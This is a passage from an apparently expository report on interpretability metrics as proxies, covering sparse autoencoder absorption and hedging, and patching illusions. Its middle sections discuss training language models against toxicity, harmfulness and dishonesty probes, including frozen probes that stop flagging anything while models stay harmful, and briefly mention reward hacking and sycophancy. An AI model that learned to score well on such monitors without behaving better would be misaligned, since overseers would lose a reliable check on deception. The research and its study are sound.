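A laboratory that selects on a score can only choose among the latents and descriptions it already has. Training optimises more strongly, because it adjusts millions of parameters in whatever way improves the score. A laboratory can train the explanation without changing the model, for example by rewarding a dictionary for being sparse. If the dictionary scores well for the wrong reasons, it gives people a misleading picture of the model. A laboratory can also train the model itself, for example by penalising it whenever a probe detects dishonesty. If the model scores well for the wrong reasons, it may behave worse than its score suggests, and the probe may no longer be useful for checking it.

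### Why sparsity became a proxy

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model represents, so researchers can't train an SAE by comparing its latents with the right answers. They rely instead on the hypothesis, summarised in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap slightly, so the model can represent more concepts than it has neurons, and any one token involves only a few concepts. If this is right, a dictionary that rebuilds every activation from a few directions should find the directions that the model uses.

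Standard training therefore minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h and λ sets the price of activity. The sum of the latents' activations is itself a stand-in for the number of active latents. Some newer designs drop it and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity produces interpretable latents. Because this training also needs no labels, most later designs aimed to reconstruct more accurately with the same number of active latents.

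*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) points out in a footnote that sparsity and reconstruction fail completely as a proxy at their limit. An infinitely wide dictionary that uses one latent per token can give every possible activation vector its own latent. It reconstructs perfectly and is as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing, because no latent captures what different activations have in common. Nobody trains such a dictionary, but the example shows that better sparsity and reconstruction need not mean a better explanation.

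### Feature absorption

A much smaller dictionary can already go wrong. Suppose that 20% of a model's inputs mention a mammal and 5% mention a pig, which is also a mammal. An SAE has room for two latents, and can use them in either of these ways:

| Dictionary | Fires on other mammals (15% of inputs) | Fires on pigs (5% of inputs) | Average firings per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "mammal" | "mammal" and "pig" | 0.25 |
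| Absorbed | "mammal except pig" | "pig" | 0.20 |

The absorbed dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well, because its pig latent adds both the mammal and pig directions. It is also sparser, so training pushes toward it. The latent that people would label "mammal" doesn't activate on a quarter of all mammals. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general concept.

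Their proof considers a family of dictionaries between these two. Let m and p be the directions for "mammal" and "pig", at right angles and of length 1. The activation is m for other mammals and m + p for pigs. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The mammal latent fires with strength (m − δp) · h and adds the direction m.
- The pig latent fires with strength p · h and adds the direction p + δm.

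On other mammals, the mammal latent fires with strength 1 and the pig latent is silent, so the reconstruction is m. On pigs, the mammal latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the pig latent with strength 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)m + (p + δm) = m + p

which is correct for every δ. The average total activation, which the training penalises, is

0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.25 − 0.05δ

More absorption always lowers the penalty, and the reconstruction error never pushes back.

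The proof compares only dictionaries within this family, so it does not show that training from a random start ends in absorption. It also lets the pig latent's direction grow longer as δ rises, whereas many SAEs fix every direction at length 1. Under that constraint the pig latent must fire more strongly, and full absorption lowers the total only to about 0.22. This is still less than 0.25, so the incentive to absorb remains.

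Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only with another. When the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent fired at about two thirds of its usual strength when both features were present.

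In Gemma-2-2B, researchers found a latent that fires on words beginning with S and classifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on the word "short", but a second latent, which seems to represent only that word, does. The second latent's direction is much less similar than the first's to the direction of a probe for "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction. In a spelling task, ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

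They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates the ablation effects. The researchers set its thresholds by inspecting examples. It also covers only the first letters of words, so the rates for other concepts could differ.

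An automated interpretability score can easily miss absorption. The describing model receives text on which the latent fires, and that text never mentions pigs. In the test that Wang and colleagues used, 10 of the 14 windows came from random places. If 5% of random windows mention pigs, the description "mammals" gets half a window wrong on average, which lowers a perfect score only to about 0.96.

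The effect on an edit can be much larger. If a "Turkish" latent had absorbed part of the developer's language latent, zeroing the language latent would do nothing on a prompt about Turkish, even if its description accurately predicted where it fired on other prompts.

### Sparsity and reconstruction against practical tests

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M to find out whether the usual training goals lead to useful dictionaries. The SAEs had roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with 20 to 1,000 of them active per token. The researchers scored each one on eight measures.

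Their measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered,

(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's normal loss when predicting text, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. A value of 1 means that the replacement does no damage. High values can be deceptive because zeroing the activations does so much damage. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 that scored 98.2% on this kind of measure. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

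Other tests in SAEBench are closer to what people want from a dictionary. In *spurious correlation removal*, a classifier meant to recognise a person's profession from the activations has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers zero a few latents related to gender and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising professions. In *RAVEL*, they edit latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, and check that it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

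A design called Matryoshka came fifth of the seven on reconstruction with fewer than 100 active latents. But with the 40 to 200 active latents that most people use, it did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably improve practical performance.

Widening the dictionary separated the scores even more clearly:

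| Measure | Most designs, as width grows | Matryoshka, as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Generally better |

A laboratory that watched only the top two rows would keep widening its dictionaries, even though most designs would get worse at isolating a concept. This decline persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents they zeroed. They needed to vary it because zeroing 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, which could make the ablation test unfair to wide dictionaries.

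Reconstruction still has some value as a guide. The oldest design, ReLU, had the worst reconstruction and also scored worse than other designs on five of the eight measures. Much of the evidence against reconstruction as a proxy comes from one design, Matryoshka, which behaved unlike all the others. Its advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared in Pythia-160M, and it often had no advantage above 200 active latents. The tests that use labels cover few concepts, so some of their results are noisy.

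The choice of sparsity involves a similar conflict. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active latents made the latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. However, ablating a latent then affected fewer of the model's output tokens, and single latents predicted known concepts better, until the dictionaries became very dense. Choosing the sparsity that gives the best explanations may therefore produce latents whose effects are less specific.

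### Feature hedging

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by changing the training objective. The dictionary consists of nested parts, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and the whole, and each part is trained to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If the mammal latent is in the smallest part and the pig latent is not, the mammal latent has to fire on pigs, because the smallest part can't otherwise reconstruct those activations.

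This solution makes another defect worse. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents blends related concepts. Suppose the SAE in the example has room for only one latent, and uses the same direction to detect and reconstruct mammals. If that direction is exactly m, the average squared error is 0.05, because the reconstruction of every pig lacks the pig direction, p. If the latent mixes m and p in a ratio of about 1 to 0.3, the error falls to 0.035. Reconstructions of cows then contain a little of p, but reconstructions of pigs improve by more than enough to compensate. A developer who steers with this "mammal" latent will also push the model towards pigs.

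Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error. Raising the penalty does not prevent hedging here because every pig is a mammal, so the blended latent fires no more often than a pure mammal latent. Hedging also requires only a correlation between concepts, which can be negative. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent for one takes on a negative component of the other.

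To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to an existing SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift along the directions of the new latents, because the new latents now represent the missing concepts separately. This shift was much larger in narrow SAEs, but even with 65,536 latents it was larger than random directions would give.

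A narrower dictionary therefore has less absorption but more hedging, and so does a Matryoshka SAE, because its inner parts are narrow. Giving the nested parts different weights improved the balance but eliminated neither defect. Because hedging affects the latents' directions, it may damage steering even when a latent fires on all the right text.

### Training networks to be selective

A dictionary can misdescribe a model without changing its behaviour, but training the model itself on an interpretability score may also affect its performance. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training objective of image classifiers that rewarded or penalised class selectivity in units. Class selectivity had already poorly predicted the damage from removing a unit.

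In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every network and dataset tested.

A network can evidently tell cats from dogs without units that respond mainly to cats. It presumably spreads the information over many units, where a score for single units does not detect it. Training against selectivity also shows whether a network needs selective units at all, which ablation could not show because it only measures how much a finished network depends on the units removed.

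Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy but did not test how well people could understand the networks. Someone might accept lower accuracy in exchange for a network that is much easier to understand, but these results do not show whether the more selective networks were easier to understand.

### Training on a toxicity probe

In more recent experiments, researchers train language models on probe readings. They hope a probe will detect misconduct that is hard to see in a model's answers. But this training may make the probe unreliable, and developers may want to use the same probe to monitor the finished model.

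Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, studied both effects in a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They had it respond to toxic online comments and used a separate text classifier to label each response as toxic or harmless. Each probe learned to predict this label from the activations in one layer, averaged over the response.

They used the probes in two kinds of training. In preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers used the probe to pick the least and most toxic response to each comment, then trained the model to favor the least toxic one over the most toxic one. For comparison, they also picked responses with the text classifier. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty equal to the probability of toxicity that a fixed probe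 assigned to its activations. This simulates a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered internet text without becoming more toxic.

The last three columns give the AUROC of probes after the model was trained. The original probes were used in that training, the held-out probes were fitted before it but not used in it, and the retrained probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

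| Training | Toxic responses | Original probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

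Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. Wehner and Fritz emphasise that preference training with probes kept toxicity more detectable than training with the text classifier did, but fine-tuning with probes kept it no more detectable than ordinary fine-tuning did. Toxicity was still detectable after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every case.

An AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks responses, so it can stay high while all the readings fall. Wehner and Fritz believe this happened to some extent. A developer who flags responses with readings above a fixed threshold would then miss toxic ones until she lowered the threshold, even though the probe still ranked them correctly.

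The study provides less evidence about whether the training worked. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the drop from 38% to 35% is well within the noise. Even the drop from 23% to 15% is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two sets of responses are independent. The researchers also call the results noisy.

Training with the text classifier did not involve a probe, yet probes became less accurate afterwards than in any other condition. Although this result has the same limits, it suggests that keeping a probe out of training may not be enough to keep it accurate. Selection could also explain part of the drop, because a better-behaved model may leave mostly borderline responses, which are harder for any probe to classify.

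### Frozen and updated probes

In the toxicity study, the fixed probe only added a penalty to another training goal. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, made probes the only source of information about good behaviour. They trained two models that already complied with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B model whose tendency to refuse had been removed and a Mistral 7B model that had never had one. They also trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest.

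At each step, the model wrote responses, and the training pushed its activations towards the side that the probes classed as harmless or honest. A KL divergence term discouraged the model from changing its answers to ordinary requests. The researchers mainly compared frozen probes with probes that they updated after every step, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations.

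A model can score well on a fixed probe without behaving any better. With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, meaning the probes no longer flagged anything. But the models' scores on StrongREJECT, which measures how far responses help with harmful requests, stayed above 0.40 in every case. With continuously updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially, while general abilities stayed close to their original level. The type of probe mattered less than whether the researchers updated it.

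The honesty test measured whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere. Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16. The test used only 100 prompts, and the researchers selected versions of the model by their honesty on this benchmark, which may inflate the scores slightly. The gain to 0.75 is still far too large to be noise.

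The harmfulness results are harder to interpret, because outright refusals made up at most 1% of the selected versions' responses. When asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other responses were empty or garbled, especially from Mistral. All of these count as harmless, but they would not satisfy a developer who wanted clear refusals. The probes can detect harmful content, but they don't specify what a good response to a harmful request looks like. After the honesty training, by contrast, responses remained coherent.

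Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). The researchers conclude that training on probes need not make later monitoring impossible.

These headline figures come from the same kind of labelled examples used to train the probes. They show that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text internally. To show that a probe would catch a trained model's remaining misconduct, researchers would have to test it on responses in which that model misbehaves.

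### Penalising what a model relies on

A probe reading indicates that a concept is present, but a developer may only want to stop the model from *using* it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes specifications of expression from specifications of reliance. A specification of expression limits how much of a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. Under a specification of reliance, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender as long as its decision does not depend on it.

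Training on reliance means penalizing the effect that a concept's direction has on the output. In one version, the penalty is the squared gradient along that direction. Other versions compare the output before and after an edit, such as deleting the concept or replacing it with its value from another input. The training target is then a predicted or measured effect instead of an observational score.

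The researchers tested this on pictures of land birds and water birds. All 2,066 training pictures showed land birds on land and water birds on water, so the network could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. They estimated a direction for the background from 64 other birds, each shown against both kinds of background. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network did worst.

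Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy, and training with the reliance penalties reached 93% to 97.7%. Some versions of the penalty left the original background direction almost perfectly readable for monitoring, but the most accurate versions reduced its readings to chance. When the researchers applied the penalty at an earlier layer, accuracy was 85.9% to 93.8%, and the original direction remained readable in every version.

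As in the experiments by Libon and colleagues, updating the direction during training helped. The researchers recalculated it every 100 training steps in their main experiments and found that more frequent updates could raise accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

The average difference between activations with and without the background gave a better direction than the probes did. The penalty requires what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern, which describes how the background changes the activations, whereas a probe supplies a filter, which is used to detect the background from them.

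Fel and colleagues also report that a reliance penalty reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without any change to the training data. They found that penalising expression suppressed reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high training reward without doing the task as intended, and the model still did well on the tasks it solved honestly. In that experiment, the original probe became much less reliable when the training gradient passed through its reading, but fitting a new linear probe restored reliability.

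Fel and colleagues also repeated the harmfulness experiment with a frozen detector. At the same level of general ability, the resulting models were less harmful and easier to monitor than those trained with continuously updated probes. Frozen probes failed in the study by Libon and colleagues, but those probes read the activations of the model in training, which every training step changes. The detector used by Fel and colleagues read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so training could improve the score only by changing what the model wrote. The preference training in the toxicity study had a similar safeguard, because the probe had read only the original model's activations.

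Whether a concept is still "monitorable" depends on the kind of monitor allowed. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels. The strictest requires the original probe to work unchanged. The others allow, in turn, a new linear probe, a nonlinear one, a different layer and a different model. A concept that is monitorable at one level may not be monitorable at a stricter one. For example, a separate model may recognise misconduct from the text even if the concept is no longer readable inside the trained model.

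### Whether to train on internals

Some people think that developers should never train on interpretability signals. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 post, which Libon and colleagues cite for this view. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2026 that the question is reasonable to study, and Libon and colleagues agree with him that both the benefits and the risks call for more experiments.

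The case against training on a probe is that developers lose an independent check on the model. Developers most want probes for detecting conduct that outputs do not reveal, such as deception. If they train on a deception probe and its readings fall, the model may have become honest or the probe may have stopped working, and they cannot tell which from the readings alone. The experiments with frozen probes show that a probe can stop working in this way. A developer who forgoes such training gives up its gains but can keep using the probe as evidence.

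In the experiments with reassuring results, the researchers could judge toxicity, harmful compliance and bird species from the output, so they knew when training had worked. Even the honesty test compared statements the model had made. A developer worried about deception may not be able to check success this way. The models were also small by current standards, and more intense training might damage probes that survived in these experiments, a question Libon and colleagues leave open. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether their models had stopped reasoning in toxic ways or had only stopped producing toxic text.

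The case for training on an interpretability score starts with the weaknesses of training on outputs, which rewards responses that look good. A capable model may learn to produce such responses without having the qualities that developers want. When the training data fit both a good and a bad way of solving a task, as in the bird pictures, the labels contain no information that separates the two, but a penalty on the model's internal representation can add it. Probes may also stop working without such penalties, if the result for the text classifier in the toxicity study holds up.

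Advocates can also point out that the damage was usually reversible, since a newly fitted probe recovered the concept in most of these experiments. This answers the objection only if developers have suitable examples for fitting the new probe. Labelled examples of toxic text are easy to get, but examples of a model deceiving people on its own initiative are much rarer. A probe fitted to lies that researchers requested may miss other kinds.

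The disagreement is therefore partly about which behaviour the probe is meant to detect. For toxicity, a developer can measure the outcome directly and replace a probe that stops working, so she risks little by training on the probe. For deception, she could train on some detectors and reserve others for evaluation. But the reserved detectors provide independent evidence only if they can fail separately from the ones used in training, and probes fitted to the same examples may miss the same cases.

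## Why interventional scores are proxies too

An ablation or a patch measures the effect of one edit on particular prompts, with a particular replacement value and output metric. Researchers usually want to know something broader, such as what a component computes or whether the model relies on it when nothing is edited. The measured effect is only a proxy for these, because it can be zero for a component that matters and large for one that the model never uses.

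### Two components with the same job

Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), and on some prompt a = b = 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would score each at zero, although together they determine the whole output.

Ablating pairs would reveal this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (the components that move information between token positions), which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 8.6 billion pairs.

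In this example, b is always active, but a backup can also switch on only when another component fails. Suppose the output is a + b, where b = 1 − a and a is normally 1. Then b is normally 0, and the whole output comes from a. Ablating a sets it to 0, which raises b to 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Something similar happens in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied from input to input.

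Hu and colleagues also describe redundancy in the brain, from an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues (2016). Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of the motor cortex show activity that predicts it. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern recovered soon afterward. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Evidently, either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

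An intervention can also exaggerate a component's role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream. Ablation in a language model is always sudden in this sense, because the later layers have fixed weights and cannot relearn the task without the missing component.

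### Patching through an unused path

Take a network whose activation for an input x is (x, 0) and whose output is the second coordinate. In normal running the output is 0 whatever x is. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. If h is the original activation and h′ the activation from another input, the patch replaces only the amount of v:

h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

For a patch from x = 1 into x = −1, h is (−1, 0) and h′ is (1, 0). The difference h′ − h is (2, 0), so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1). The patched activation is (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1.

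This result alone could mislead a researcher into concluding that the diagonal carries information about x to the output. The output depends only on the second coordinate, which is constant, while x changes only the first. Because the diagonal includes both coordinates, patching along it turns variation in the first into a change in the second. Patching either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, leaves the output at 0.

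Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call a direction like the first coordinate *causally disconnected* and one like the second *dormant*. They looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the task from Munigety's experiments, in which the model should complete a sentence about Mary and John with the recipient's name.

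Kevin Wang and colleagues studied this task in 2023 and found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. They found no significant contribution from layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers with a matrix, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are causally disconnected.

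Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the two names had swapped places. They ran the search in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. They tested the directions on sentences with new names and templates.

In the table, a 100% loss of preference means the model on average no longer favours the right name over the wrong one. Larger values mean it favours the wrong one.

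| What the patch replaces | Loss of preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, while patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without the part that three of the later name-picking heads cannot read, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger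 effect than the original one, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

They expect such directions in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, so some direction in its hidden activations will vary with it. The output matrix can map another hidden direction to the one that the later component reads. DAS can combine these two hidden directions into one.

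Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. This may explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP. Earlier researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also relies on a disconnected part.

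### Whether these cases are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effects as facts about how networks represent information across many neurons. They argue that activations naturally vary in disconnected directions, so a good explanation may include some of that variation.

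Their main example is a toy network from the original paper, with activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Patching along either the third coordinate or (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output to the other input's value. Makelov and colleagues call the third coordinate faithful and (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third coordinate, only 20% of its effect remains, so the test would reject a direction that both sides accept.

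The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but this figure comes from a shortened direction that Wu and colleagues don't rescale. They say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it restores the whole effect. The illusory direction then passes the test too, because everything that can affect the output in this network lies along one line, through (0, 2, 1), and both directions end up on it. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions here, though their calculation doesn't show it correctly. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 dimensions that can affect the output, so different directions need not end up on the same line, and the toy example doesn't discredit the results there.

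Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in the MLP simply failed, since the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task 91.6% of the time. They warn that a patch can cause a large loss of preference without changing behaviour. For example, if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the loss is about 50%. However, GPT-2 starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a loss of 46.7% would lower them to about 6.5 to 1, which is a real shift. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

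The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so the search only had to find a direction that produced the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues would expect many directions to do this, but few of them to work for other facts.

The two groups agree about what GPT-2 does. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped about 70% of answers with edits to the residual stream and 4% with edits to the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that still changes the output. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely to happen in every such layer, and the result with random matrices supports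 them. The patch shows that editing the MLP can change the answer, but it is weak evidence that the MLP passes on name order in an unedited run, and the result for the whole MLP is evidence against this.

### Activations that no input produces

In the two-coordinate network, no input produces the activation (0, 1). The weights still determine an output for it, but training never directly optimized that output, so it may be weak evidence of how the network handles real inputs.

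Replacing a layer's whole activation with its activation on another input always gives an activation that some input can produce. Wu and colleagues write that this is true of patches by construction, but it isn't true of a patch along a single direction. In the three-coordinate network, the first and third coordinates are equal on every real input, but even the uncontroversial patch produces (x, 0, x′), where x′ is the other input.

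An unnatural activation therefore does not prove that a result is spurious. Sometimes an unnatural edit is the only way to test what an output depends on. If two coordinates always match, as in the example from Guo and colleagues, a researcher has to set them to different values to find out which one matters.

An interventional score may depend heavily on how unnatural the edit is. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by merging the 512 units in one layer into 256, then tested how often the original and simplified networks gave the same answer after matching edits. Each edit took the activations from one image and replaced each merged unit's value, with probability p, with its value from a second image. The networks agreed 98.4% of the time at p = 0.1, but only 55.9% at p = 0.5, where about half of the values came from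 each image.

The simplified network has no single fidelity score. Someone who plans mild edits needs the first figure, and someone who wants to know whether the units work independently learns more from the second. The choice of measure also mattered more for severe edits. In another comparison at p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee compared only the chosen digits and 0.578 when he compared the output probabilities, while at p = 0.2 or below the measures were statistically indistinguishable. Gradient forecasts similarly worked best for small steering steps.

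### Searching for an alignment

Interventions can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For the name task, one candidate algorithm determines whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. A researcher replaces the giver's position in the algorithm with the value from a second sentence, makes the matching patch in the network, and checks whether the two give the same answer. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

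To make the matching patch, she needs an alignment map, an invertible function φ that transforms a layer's activations so that certain coordinates hold the intermediate value. She patches those coordinates and applies φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. DAS uses a linear φ, but the theory of causal abstraction, on which DAS is based, allows any invertible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If φ can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

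- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, if each input produces a distinct activation, φ can identify the input from its activation, and φ⁻¹ can then map the patched coordinates to an activation that produces the required answer. The alignment map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to read out the result.

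The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested networks that do not. Sutter and colleagues searched for the name algorithm in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a multi-layer neural network as the map. On sentences held out from training the map, accuracy was near perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, though only the two largest models learn the task even when fully trained. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000.

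With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps aligned well in the first two layers and much worse in the third, which might suggest that the third layer no longer held the intermediate values. With a flexible map, the difference between layers disappeared. But even a flexible map does not align every algorithm in practice. For an algorithm that copies the first input, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, a result Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the map they used.

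Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. The restriction also doesn't give full protection, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights was linear too. A more direct safeguard is a null baseline, in which the researcher runs the same search with the same map on a randomly initialised network and counts only how much higher the trained network scores as evidence of something learned. She needs this baseline because the search trains φ to raise the interventional score, which makes the score a target.

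### Necessity and sufficiency

Two questions recur in tests of a component: does the behaviour stop without it, and does the component bring the behaviour back? *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which proposes a unified evaluation framework for the field, lists necessity and sufficiency among its mathematical foundations. To turn them into scores, let g measure the behaviour on a normal prompt and g₀ on an altered prompt that removes it. For a set of components S,

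necessity = (g − g with S taken from the altered run) / (g − g₀)

sufficiency = (g₀ with S taken from the normal run − g₀) / (g − g₀)

The first is the intervention effect from the start of the report, rescaled so that 1 means a complete loss. The second is the recovery score that Asiaee uses for patching. Both are easy to calculate for small networks in which a and b equal 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one:

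| Output | Necessity of a | Sufficiency of a |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ |

A researcher who reports both scores can tell a component that has a backup from one that needs a partner, which she couldn't do with either score alone.

A high necessity score can mislead if the component supports the model's general functioning. Removing it may damage the model's grammar, which would hurt every task that involves writing a sentence. A high sufficiency score may come from a dormant path, as with the diagonal patch, or may fail to single out a mechanism. In Asiaee's tests on the name task, restoring 3 attention heads recovered 96.4% of GPT-2's preference for the right name, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both scores are near the ceiling, so we can't conclude from them that the smaller set is the whole mechanism.

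Asiaee limits the recovery score on each prompt to between 0 and 1, which can hide cases where a patch makes the behaviour worse. If a patch fully restores the behaviour on half of the prompts and pushes it equally far in the wrong direction on the other half, the average score is 0 without the limit but 0.5 with it.

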